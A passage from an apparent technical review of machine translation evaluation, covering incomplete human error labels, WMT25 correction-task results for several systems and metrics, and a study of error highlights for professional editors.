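The human labels are also incomplete. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled professional translators annotated errors under a more careful procedure called RATE. WMT's annotations covered only 21% of the errors they found, whereas two automatic systems, XCOMET-XXL and GEMBA-MQM, covered 33 to 44%. Some of the "false alarms" in the span task may therefore be real errors that WMT's annotators missed. Coverage doesn't measure how many correct words the automatic systems also marked.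 Some of the extra errors may not matter to readers, because RATE includes a severity level for negligible or arguable errors. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) leaves out that level when it converts RATE annotations to MQM.

Missing error labels are a bigger problem for release decisions than for ranking translation systems. A segment labelled error-free may still contain an error, and an evaluator that correctly rejects it loses points.

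### Correcting with and without marked errors

WMT25's correction task used 1,000 translations for each of six language pairs, all from English. Participants received a quality score and marked error spans with each translation, though they didn't have to use them. The organisers measured the average change in the COMETKiwi22 score, and as a check the change in BLEURT, a learned metric that uses a reference. Six of the eight systems show the main approaches:

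| System | Method | COMETKiwi22 | BLEURT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SurreyPAI-S1 | Picks a model according to the quality score and retranslates, using the quality information | +0.020 | +0.010 |
| Phrase-S1 | Improves fluency, reasoning in steps, without the quality information | +0.003 | −0.011 |
| Baseline 1 | Gemma 3 translates from scratch | 0.000 | +0.003 |
| Baseline 2 | Gemma 3 edits the translation, using XCOMET's evaluation | 0.000 | −0.004 |
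| Phrase-S3 | Corrects only errors, without the quality information | −0.006 | −0.118 |
| SurreyPAI-S2 | Blanks out the marked words and fills the gaps | −0.011 | −0.011 |

The two baselines are the closest comparison of correction with and without marked errors, because both use the same model. Editing with XCOMET's evaluation did better in Czech, Russian and Ukrainian, translating from scratch did better in Icelandic, Japanese and Chinese, and on average they tied. This shows no clear benefit from marked errors, though the comparison isn't clean, since only the editing baseline saw the original translation.

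SurreyPAI-S2, which relied most heavily on the marked spans, had the worst average COMETKiwi22 score. If its spans were about as imprecise as XCOMET's were in the span task, it mostly blanked out text that the annotators had considered correct. The winner, SurreyPAI-S1, hardly counts as a correction system because it replaced nearly the whole text. Its published ratio of improvement to editing implies more edits than the original had words.

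COMETKiwi22 is also a doubtful measure for this task because it ranked systems poorly in the same competition. The organisers split the data into 160 overlapping batches, and SurreyPAI-S1 won 157 of them. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a bias in COMETKiwi22 would affect every batch. BLEURT also ranked SurreyPAI-S1 first, which is more reassuring. The organisers report changes in a version of chrF too, but these look unreliable. SurreyPAI-S1 rewrote nearly everything, yet its reported change is exactly zero in five of six languages.

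Seven of the eight systems improved the Icelandic translations, which were comparatively weak. Only the winner improved the Japanese ones, and the other seven lowered their average. These results suggest that damage was common where the original translations were good, though the averages don't show how many correct sentences each system spoiled. A company could limit such damage by sending only low-scoring translations for correction, if the scores were reliable enough to identify the ones that needed it.

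Marked errors can also guide human editors. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared error highlights made by people with automatic ones by having 42 professional editors correct machine translations in two language directions. The source of the highlights made only a modest difference. Their usefulness depended heavily on the subject of the text, the language and the editor's speed, so a company would have to test highlights with its own editors before paying for a more accurate error marker.
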